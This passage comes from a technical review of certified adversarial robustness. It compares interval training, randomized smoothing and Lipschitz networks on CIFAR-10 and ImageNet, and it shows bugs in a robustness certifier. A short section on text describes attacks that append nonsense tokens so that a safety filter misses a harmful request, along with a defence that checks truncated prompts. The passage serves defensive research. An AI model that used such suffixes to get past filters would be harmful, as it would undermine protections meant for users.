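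The teacher may help by giving the student a finite target. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a bigger lead for the correct class, however big the lead already is. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90 percent and "dog" 5 percent, the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is the natural logarithm of 18, or about 2.9, and training does not reward a larger one.

The table below gives published CIFAR-10 results in percent, with standard accuracy before certified accuracy.

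| Method | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex outer bounds, single network (2018) | not given / 53.9 | not given / 21.8 |
| Interval training (2021 version) | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 |
| SortNet, special architecture (2022) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| SABR (2023) | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 |
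| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |

At 2/255, the large improvement came from SABR, which gained about 12 points of standard accuracy and 10 points of certified accuracy over interval training. Later gains are small, and tuning could explain much of them. Kaulen and colleagues gave several older methods an equal, automated search for good settings. Their SABR network with the highest standard accuracy reached 82.0 percent, with 64.1 percent certified, about as good as CC-Dist. They treat differences of up to half a point as ties. By that rule, AD-CERT ties with CC-Dist on certified accuracy, but its standard accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

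All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on held-out training images instead, test results at 2/255 were worse for every method they tried.

TinyImageNet is harder, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and researchers usually test on it at a radius of only 1/255. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 28.2 percent, against 19.8 percent for well-tuned interval training. But Kaulen and colleagues' search raised the older MTL-IBP to 30.7 percent, and both methods had a standard accuracy of about 40 percent. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to the same image size, CC-Dist averaged 28.6 percent standard accuracy and 14.1 percent certified accuracy.

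### What the proof adds to the cost

Melis and colleagues compare students with their teachers, which separates the capability lost to provability from the capability lost to resisting attacks in general. The loss is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Loss | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
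| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 0.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 9.5 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 19.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

The loss column understates the total drop in accuracy because the teachers had already lost some accuracy when they were trained to resist attacks. Mao and colleagues' undefended version of the same seven-layer network scored 91.3 percent on CIFAR-10. AD-CERT scores about 12 points lower than that at 2/255, with adversarial training accounting for less than 3 of those points and provability for the rest. At 8/255, it scores about 38 points lower, and the two account for almost equal shares.

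The 19.9-point loss at 8/255 also depends on the choice of teacher. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers and reported the one whose student had the highest certified accuracy. That teacher also had the lowest standard accuracy. The other three scored between 76 and 79 percent, but their students scored about the same as the reported student, so the loss was between 22 and 26 points. A range of 20 to 26 points is a fairer summary. At 2/255, the loss depends on the method. CC-Dist's student was only 6.7 points behind its teacher, with nearly the same certified accuracy as AD-CERT.

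Training for provability also takes more computing power. According to Melis and colleagues, an interval-training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. AD-CERT also attacks each image and runs the teacher on it, so with the settings they chose, each step takes about ten times as long as an ordinary one at 2/255, where the attack has eight stages, and about three times as long at 8/255, where it has one.

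### Why progress stalled at the larger radius

Certification can work well even at a large radius. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, yet AD-CERT certifies 94 percent of the images and loses almost no standard accuracy. The digits are nearly black and white, so their shapes stay visible after large changes in brightness. In small colour photographs, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can remove much more of the information that separates the classes. Even the teacher, which does not have to be verifiable, withstands attacks on only 42 percent of CIFAR-10 images at that radius.

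The student loses more accuracy at 8/255 because the intervals start four times as wide as at 2/255, which tends to leave more neurons undecided. Training has to give the interval loss much more weight to keep the bounds usable, which is probably why the student's standard accuracy falls so far.

Better verifiers can't do much about this. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student withstands attacks on 36.7 percent of images, and the verifier certifies 35.8 percent. No proof can succeed on an image that an attack has already caused the student to misclassify, so a perfect verifier would add less than one percentage point. At 2/255, it could add up to 3.3 points.

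Newer training methods haven't helped much either. With careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues got plain interval training, the oldest of the interval methods, to 35.4 percent certified and 51.0 percent standard accuracy at 8/255. AD-CERT beats that by half a point of certified accuracy and less than three points of standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has been marginal since interval training began. In De Palma's experiments, teachers improved standard accuracy by about a point at 8/255, but the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

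The one clear advance came from changing the network itself. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is stable by design, as was the network with the 0.7 lead in the hospital example, but its stability is against per-pixel changes. No output score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so at a radius of 8/255 a lead of more than 16/255 is enough for a certificate. Checking this takes a single ordinary pass through the network, with no intervals that widen from layer to layer.

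SortNet reaches 40.4 percent certified accuracy at 8/255, more than four points above the best ReLU network, and its standard accuracy is slightly higher too. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius, but Jovanović and colleagues point to a theorem that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function. If the limits are not fundamental, the obstacle is finding such a network through training, or the size it would need to be.

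But SortNet's design has drawbacks. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is about eight points lower than AD-CERT's, and on TinyImageNet it is ten points lower. Even at 8/255, where SortNet does best, later training with extra images from a generative model raised its certified accuracy only slightly, to 41.8 percent.

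## What does certification by random noise cost?

The proofs in the previous section track ranges of values through every layer of a network, which has largely confined them to small images. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with a classifier of any size. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, takes the majority answer, and converts the size of the majority into a radius within which that answer can't change. This method accounts for nearly all the strong certified results on full-size ImageNet photographs. But it reduces accuracy, multiplies the computing power needed for each prediction, and gives a proof that holds with high probability instead of certainty.

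### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that most later work uses. Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every value in the image, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer f gives most often. Write pA for the probability of that answer and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image closer than

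radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where distance is Euclidean (L2). Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If sigma is 0.5, and 90 percent of the noisy copies get one answer and 10 percent another, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The formula works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image are nearly the same collection, so the vote can't differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier that loses its majority fastest has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of length d reduces a 90 percent vote to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With σ at 0.5, the vote reaches 50 percent when d is 0.64. No classifier with the same vote loses its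 majority faster, so the radius is safe for all of them, and nobody can prove a larger one from the vote shares alone. An earlier version of smoothing, by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, used inequalities from differential privacy and proved smaller radii for the same votes.

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains 150,528 values, so noise with a sigma of 0.5 has a typical length of about 194. The certified changes are hundreds of times smaller. A certified radius of 1 covers changing one value from its minimum to its maximum, or shifting 1,000 values by 8/255 each. If the change is spread evenly over the whole photograph, the radius covers less than 1/255 per value, so smoothing offers little protection against the per-pixel attacks of the previous section.

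### Confidence and noise

Nobody can calculate a neural network's vote shares exactly, so they have to be estimated from a sample. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share with 99.9 percent confidence. They assumed every other vote went to the runner-up. The chance that the stated radius is too large is therefore at most 0.1 percent for any one image.

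More votes give a tighter limit. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 89.7 percent, and with a sigma of 0.5 the radius is 0.63. If 90 of 100 agree, the limit is only 77.5 percent and the radius is 0.38. Even when the vote is unanimous, the radius can't exceed 1.5 times sigma with 100 votes, 3.2 times with 10,000 or 3.8 times with 100,000. So with a sigma of 0.5, even 100,000 votes can't certify a radius of 2.

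A larger sigma increases every certified radius in proportion, including the maximum, but it also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a standard accuracy of 67 percent with a sigma of 0.25, 57 percent with 0.5 and 44 percent with 1. They had already trained each classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images usually performs poorly with this much noise.

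### The ImageNet record

Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of test images at a radius of 1 and 19 percent at a radius of 2. Hadi Salman and colleagues raised these figures to 45 percent and about 27 percent in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They designed an attack on the whole vote instead of on a single noisy copy, and trained the classifier on the images the attack produced.

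Progress at a radius of 1 then stopped. Six later training methods, published up to 2022, scored between 42 and 45 percent. The next advance came from denoised smoothing, which Salman and others had proposed in 2020. It puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier to clean each noisy copy, so the classifier needs no training on noise. The proof still holds because the formula applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

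The first denoisers, which Salman and others trained for the purpose, gave a certified accuracy of only 14 percent at a radius of 1. In 2021, Kyungmin Lee reached 24 percent with an early diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a newer public diffusion model with a public classifier and reached 54.3 percent without training anything. They only had to find the diffusion step whose noise level matched sigma, rescale the image accordingly, and run the denoiser once.

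Training the diffusion model to generate pictures also made it a better denoiser. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with noise at a sigma of 0.5. A standard classifier got 60.1 percent of the cleaned images right when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level. It got 72.3 percent right when the same kind of denoiser was trained on the full range of noise levels that picture generation requires.

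The public classifier had also learned from images outside the benchmark, which explains part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test without outside data and briefly retrained a smaller classifier on denoised images. This classifier reached 63.8 percent at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4 percent for the best earlier method without outside data. The approach still had an advantage without the extra images, but a much smaller one than on ImageNet.

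*DensePure* (2022) uses the same kinds of off-the-shelf models but denoises each noisy copy several times. Each run produces a slightly different picture, and the classifier's majority answer across the runs counts as one vote. Carlini and colleagues had found that running the full diffusion process once did worse than a single denoising step, because the full process tends to add details that can change what the picture shows. Voting over several runs probably cancels out the effect of many of these details.

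The table gives results for ImageNet in percent, with standard accuracy before certified accuracy.

| Method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 57 / 37 | 44 / 19 |
| Training on attacked noisy images (2019) | not given / 45 | 40 / 27 |
| Single diffusion denoising (2022) | 77.1 / 54.3 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| Repeated diffusion denoising (2022) | not given / 67.0 | not given / 42.2 |

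Small differences between such figures mean little, because certification is so slow that researchers test only a sample of the images. Cohen and colleagues used 500 images, for a margin of error of about four percentage points, and Carlini and colleagues used 1,000, for a margin of about three. The gain from 45 to 54.3 percent is too large to be luck, but the differences among the six earlier methods could easily be.

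At larger radii, a single denoising helps less. At a radius of 2, an ensemble of purpose-trained networks from 2021 had already certified 30.4 percent of images, slightly more than Carlini and colleagues' method. At a radius of 3, the ensemble certified 23.4 percent and their method 13.1 percent. Heavy noise leaves so little of the original picture that the denoiser often fills the gaps with features of another class.

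Carlini and colleagues' classifier also provides a nearly matched baseline for measuring the loss of capability. Without noise, it labels 88.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Smoothing reduces this to 82.8 percent with a sigma of 0.25, 77.1 percent with 0.5 and 60.0 percent with 1. The version with a sigma of 0.5, which certifies a radius of 1, therefore makes twice as many errors as the original, and the version with a sigma of 1, which certifies a radius of 2, makes three and a half times as many.

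### What the accuracy tables leave out

A smoothed classifier must process each new image once per vote, while an ordinary classifier processes it only once. With a ResNet-50 and a single consumer graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, so their sample of 500 took about 15 hours.

Diffusion denoising also increases the computation needed for each vote. Carlini and colleagues' denoiser has 552 million parameters and their classifier 305 million, compared with roughly 25 million for a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, they used smaller models and could process 825 noisy copies a second, so the 100,000 votes for one image took about two minutes. On ImageNet, they used only 10,000 votes but report 1.5 seconds per copy on a data-centre graphics card. Taken at face value, that is about four hours per image. *DensePure* further multiplies the computation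 by the number of denoising runs per vote.

A user who wants only an answer, with no radius, needs far fewer votes. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and was right 65 percent of the time. It abstained on 12 percent of the photographs because the vote was too close, a share that fell to 1 percent with 10,000 votes. But an attacker can make the classifier abstain by altering an image until the vote is almost tied.

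Certifying a modest radius need not take 100,000 votes either. With a sigma of 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of just over 84 percent. If 40 copies in a row get the expected answer, the share is high enough with 99.9 percent confidence. Repeated checks raise the chance of an error, so a program can't simply stop at the first good result, but some statistical methods account for the repeated checks. In a recent comparison, one of them, by Voracek (2024), cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy.

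As Brau and colleagues point out, higher confidence requires more computing power, so the two drawbacks of smoothing are linked. They contrast smoothing to networks that have built-in stability, which give an answer that is certain after one pass. Smoothing also limits how sharply the output can respond to the input, but by averaging over noise rather than through the design of the layers.

### Two attempts from 2026

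The comparison that includes Voracek's method comes from Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, who try to avoid classifying noisy copies altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the clean image through the network once, and calculate how its internal features respond to tiny changes in the pixels.
2. Assume that the features respond to the noise in the same proportion, and work out how widely the class scores would spread.
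3. Replace that spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for random sets of probabilities.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the formula, which is much cheaper than running the network, and put the winning share into Cohen and colleagues' equation.

This took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the time for a CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 46.5 percent on ImageNet at a radius of 1, without training on noise.

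These radii are probably not guarantees. The 99.9 percent confidence applies to samples from the formula, not to the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the third step is accurate when the scores vary little, but the second step is reliable only for small changes, and noise with a sigma of 0.5 is not small. The radius does not account for error in either step.

Their own results show how large the error can be. When they took real votes from a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the right answer had a provable majority on only 8.4 percent of images. The shortcut, also without training on noise, reported 85.4 percent. At a radius of 1, real votes certified none of the images, while the shortcut reported 75.2 percent. No one has proved a limit on this gap, so the shortcut gives a fast estimate rather than a certificate.

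In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) aim to improve accuracy rather than speed. Their design, HyCAS, adds random noise inside the network as well as to the image, and limits how much each block of layers can amplify a change. On ImageNet, its standard accuracy is 69.2 percent with a sigma of 0.5, and its certified accuracy is 41.1 percent at a radius of 1 and 24.8 percent at a radius of 2. On a public set of chest X-rays, with a sigma of 1, its certified accuracy is 41.4 percent at a radius of 1, compared with 34.1 percent for the best earlier method they tested.

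The ImageNet results are less impressive than they look. Dhar and colleagues' comparison lists standard smoothing's certified accuracy as zero at a radius of 1 with a sigma of 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent with those settings. The figures in that row match Cohen and colleagues' results at twice the radius, so they were probably miscopied. The comparison also omits diffusion denoising, which scores much higher. At both radii, HyCAS scores lower than even the adversarially trained classifier from 2019.

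The result at a radius of 2 needs particular care because no vote of 100,000 can certify that radius with a sigma of 0.5. It must rest on HyCAS's second certificate, which requires the whole network to at most double any change. Dhar and colleagues prove this limit for each block, but these factors multiply across blocks, so ten blocks could amplify a change about a thousandfold. To compensate, the researchers scale down the final layer, but this also shrinks the lead the certificate depends on.

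HyCAS does not save computing power either. It still uses 100,000 samples, and each pass through the network takes 68.3 milliseconds instead of 4.6. The passes for a single photograph would take almost two hours if run one after another.

### Certificates for text and prompts

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because a word like "not" can't be changed slightly. Smoothing for text hides words at random instead. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word message as harmful or harmless by majority vote, with each vote based on 10 words chosen at random. If an attacker replaces three words, about 73 percent of the votes stay the same because they use none of the replaced words. A label with more than about 77 percent of the original vote therefore keeps its majority, whatever the new words are.

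Accuracy falls because each vote is based on only a tenth of the message's words. If each vote showed 50 words instead of ten, 88 percent of the votes would include a replaced word, and even a unanimous vote would prove nothing. Ten words may be enough to recognise a topic, but a single missing word can change the meaning of a request to a language model.

One method of defending against words that an attacker adds to a prompt needs no randomness. Some attacks append apparent nonsense to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer detects it. To guard against up to 20 added tokens (words or pieces of words), a program runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so if the filter detects that request, the attack must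 fail. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches.

This takes 21 runs of the filter instead of one. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the program has to try every combination of deletions, which means checking 166,751 versions for three insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens. Harmless prompts can also be blocked more often, because they must pass every check. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless versions, the false-alarm rate with 21 checks is between 1 and 21 percent, depending on how often the errors coincide. The guarantee covers only attacks that add up to the stated number of tokens, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

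## Do larger networks with built-in stability lose less?

Larger networks do lose less, but on ImageNet each doubling in size has added only one or two percentage points of certified accuracy. Networks with built-in stability, like the one with the 0.7 lead in the hospital example, need only one ordinary pass to certify an answer, but large ones used to be too slow to train. In 2026 a design called LipNeXt reached two billion parameters, making it the main test of whether scale reduces the loss of accuracy.

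### A certificate from one pass

A network is L-Lipschitz if its list of output scores never moves more than L times as far as its input does, with both distances Euclidean. Call the top score's lead over the runner-up the margin. No change shorter than

radius = margin / (L × √2)

can alter the answer. The √2 appears because the most damaging change lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally. If the scores move a total distance of 1, each of the two can move by 0.71, which closes the gap by 1.41.

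Suppose a network with L equal to 1 gives "cat" a score of 1.5 and "dog" 1.2. The margin is 0.3 and the radius is 0.21. Researchers usually test these networks at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, so the answer passes. If L were 2, the radius would be 0.11 and the answer would fail. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 14 percent of the brightness range, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.65/255 each. Changing every pixel by 2/255 would require a much larger radius, so these results aren't comparable with those for interval training.

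A big lead guarantees little if L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. The other, a 1-Lipschitz network, had a certified radius of 0.24.

Calculating L exactly for an ordinary network is NP-hard, and multiplying the limits of its layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Designers therefore make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product is 1. Fixing L at 1 does not in itself reduce accuracy, because multiplying all the scores by ten would raise both the lead and L tenfold, leaving their ratio unchanged. Many training objectives already rescale the scores by a "temperature", which *LiST* (2026) points out is equivalent to changing L. Accuracy falls when the network is trained to produce a large lead relative to L.

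Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured that loss against an unusually well-matched baseline by training the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 several times and changing only one setting in the training objective. When that setting favoured accuracy, the network classified 93.2 percent of test images correctly and certified none. When it favoured large leads, accuracy fell to 76.8 percent, but the network certified 61.7 percent of images. The guarantee reduced standard accuracy by 16.4 points and more than tripled the errors, while the architecture alone barely reduced accuracy.

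### Why orthogonal layers were slow to train

A layer that never enlarges a change may still shrink it. If each of 30 layers shrank changes by a tenth, only 4 percent of a change would reach the output, and the leads would be tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers but preserve its length. For the same reason, they replace the ReLU, which discards negative numbers, with functions such as MaxMin, which sorts each pair of numbers, larger first.

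The difficulty is that an ordinary training step adds a small amount to each weight, after which the matrix is no longer orthogonal. The usual remedy was to train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step. The Cayley layer, from 2021, uses the formula

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where A is a matrix equal to minus its own transpose. This means inverting a matrix for every layer at every step, then working backwards through the inversion to find the gradient. Convolutions, which slide one small set of weights across the image, are harder still. The program has to translate the image into frequencies and convert a separate matrix of complex numbers for each one.

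Two later designs, SOC and LOT, use approximations that caused problems. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that LOT ran out of memory on the wider networks they tried for TinyImageNet, and that its layers were not orthogonal with a common choice of starting weights. They also cite earlier evidence that SOC's layers may not be 1-Lipschitz, because SOC cuts off an infinite series. In that case, its certificates would be invalid.

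Their own network, BRONet, builds each layer from reflections:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V is a tall, thin matrix of free weights. The formula reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 0), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), which has the same length. The formula is exact, and it only requires inverting a small matrix because V has few columns.

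BRONet also uses a new training objective, which puts less weight on images the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin, so that it can improve on others. On ImageNet, this objective raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3 to 36.6 percent. The reflections themselves added half a percentage point, as did a change to how the network shrinks the image.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table gives results at a radius of 36/255 in percent, with standard accuracy before certified accuracy.

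| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 / 61.4 | not given |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83 million | 81.0 / 69.8 | 87.0 / 78.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 / 70.6 | 87.2 / 78.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 / 73.2 | 88.2 / 79.2 |
| Larger LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | not given | 92.7 / 81.7 |

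Little of this progress comes from better orthogonal layers. Lai and colleagues put the 2021 Cayley layers into a modern architecture, with their new objective and generated images, and got 77.7 percent certified accuracy. Their own layers reached 78.3 percent in the same test.

Generated images have helped much more. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) had already used them to bring a network with LOT layers to 69.05 percent, about four points above the previous record. For the LiResNet result in the table, Hu, Leino and colleagues (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, 2023) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's own training images and used it to generate new ones. They then scored the new images with a separate classifier and discarded the worst fifth. BRONet and LipNeXt used images from the same source, about four million for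 CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 real training images.

The generator learned only from CIFAR-10, but the classifier that filtered its output had first trained on 940 million outside images, so the results in the right-hand column benefit indirectly from those images. The 92.7 percent standard accuracy is only about a point below the 94 percent that Prach and Lampert got from an ordinary network, but their network trained without generated images, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

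LipNeXt's best certified accuracy with generated images is 8.5 points higher than its best without them. The images account for 6 of those points, and doubling the network accounts for the other 2.5. Without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2 to 73.2 percent but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. AOL, a design from 2022, certifies 49.0 percent at the larger radius, although its standard accuracy is only 71.6 percent.

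### How LipNeXt trains at scale

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the conversion step by never letting the weights stop being orthogonal, apart from small rounding errors. Their optimizer works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient and remove the part that would pull the matrix away from the orthogonal ones.
2. Turn what remains into a small rotation and multiply the weights by it. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.
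3. Every few steps, go back to the earlier weights and make only half of the combined move, which steadies training.
4. After each pass through the data, reset every matrix to the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

The rotation in the second step is the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where A is again equal to minus its transpose. Computing it exactly takes too long. But large networks learn in small steps, so A is small and the first few terms are usually enough. In two dimensions, for a rotation of 0.01 radians, the first three terms stretch lengths by about one part in 800 million. These errors add up over many steps, and the fourth step removes them. The whole procedure adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

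LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt shifts features directly. Each block rotates the features at every position, shifts one sixteenth of them up by one position, another sixteenth down, another left and another right, then rotates them back. The next matrix can then combine information from neighbouring positions. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 73.2 to 53.6 percent.

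Because these operations are simple, LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, which are fast on modern hardware. LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision, and BRONet uses complex numbers, which need higher precision. On eight data-centre graphics cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes.

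### What size bought on ImageNet

The table again gives standard accuracy before certified accuracy, in percent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not given |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not given |
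| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies eight points more than LiResNet, and its standard accuracy is more than twice as high. At 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters and no generated images certifies only half a point more than BRONet, which uses generated images and has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

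Hu and colleagues trained a series of networks on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at a radius of 1. All the networks had 32 layers, but their width ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 features per position, giving them from about 64 million to a billion parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, certified accuracy rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent and standard accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent. Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off.

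Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4 to 26.9 percent, but 128 layers gave 26.8 percent. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

On the full set of classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy and 0.8 points of standard accuracy. Smoothing certified 37 percent at this radius in 2019 and has since passed 50 percent. At 1.3 points per doubling, LipNeXt would need more than eleven further doublings, to over four trillion parameters, to match the 2019 figure. One doubling is a weak basis for a forecast, but it suggests that size alone won't close the gap soon. The loss of standard accuracy also remains large, with the biggest LipNeXt misclassifying 59 percent of unaltered images at a radius of 1.

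### The return to more data

Prach and Lampert found that, with total computation held constant, each doubling of the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. At that rate, gaining 10 points takes about four times as many images, and gaining 20 takes about sixteen times as many. The gains must eventually shrink, and on the easier MNIST digits they had already begun to. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

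One reason stable networks need so much data is that they can't use faint patterns. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much each varies from picture to picture, and removed the 512 strongest. Only 2 percent of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85 percent accuracy on new images. A 1-Lipschitz network could certify only about 9 percent of even its own training images. It has to rely on the strong components, which are harder to generalise from. An ordinary network using only the 16 strongest, which hold 72 percent of the variation, learned its training images almost perfectly but got just 43 percent of new ones right.

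Researchers disagree about whether size or data is the main obstacle. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that stable networks lack capacity, since earlier LiResNets stopped improving after about a dozen blocks and could not fully fit even CIFAR-10's training images. But Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes over the data, without the usual random crops and flips, and certified nearly all the training images. Certified accuracy on new images was much lower, which suggests that the main obstacle on CIFAR-10 is too little data. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results support this, because beyond a certain size its certified accuracy fell unless it also trained on generated images.

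Adding generated images to the training data also has diminishing returns unless the network grows too, so size and data probably have to increase together. The LipNeXt runs on ImageNet increased only size, which may be one reason the second billion parameters added so little.

### The obstacle of attention

The largest AI models are mostly transformers, and their central operation, attention, is not Lipschitz. An attention layer compares parts of its input by multiplying them together, and the results determine how much each part draws on the others. The larger the numbers in the input, the more a small change can alter the output, so no single L holds for every input.

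Researchers have tried replacing attention's multiplication with a measure of distance, which gives a limit, but the limit gets worse as the input gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with a Lipschitz version. Researchers have mostly used these changes to make training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows some of the transformer's general layout but has no attention layers, so its results don't show that a language model could be certified in the same way.

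### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code for GloRo, a 2021 method that estimates L during training and uses it to certify answers. They found three flaws:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant at one step. If a layer's weights were small enough, this made L come out far too low.
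- **Tied scores.** If all the scores were equal, the program certified the answer at any radius, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input.
- **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, L came out as zero, and the program certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by taking an ordinary, fragile network for MNIST digits and repeatedly halving the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged, but the program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true figure was at most about 13 percent.

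GloRo's method also had a weakness. It uses power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch its input, repeatedly applying the layer's matrix to a trial vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, L is too small and the radius is too large. An estimate of 1.0 when the true value is 1.1 overstates every radius by 10 percent.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the value from above, and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On normally trained networks, certified accuracy was only 0.01 points lower with the new certifier than with the old one on MNIST, 0.03 points lower on pictures of clothing and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. The flaws are a serious danger when an attacker supplies the network or the image, but they probably haven't inflated most published figures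 by much.

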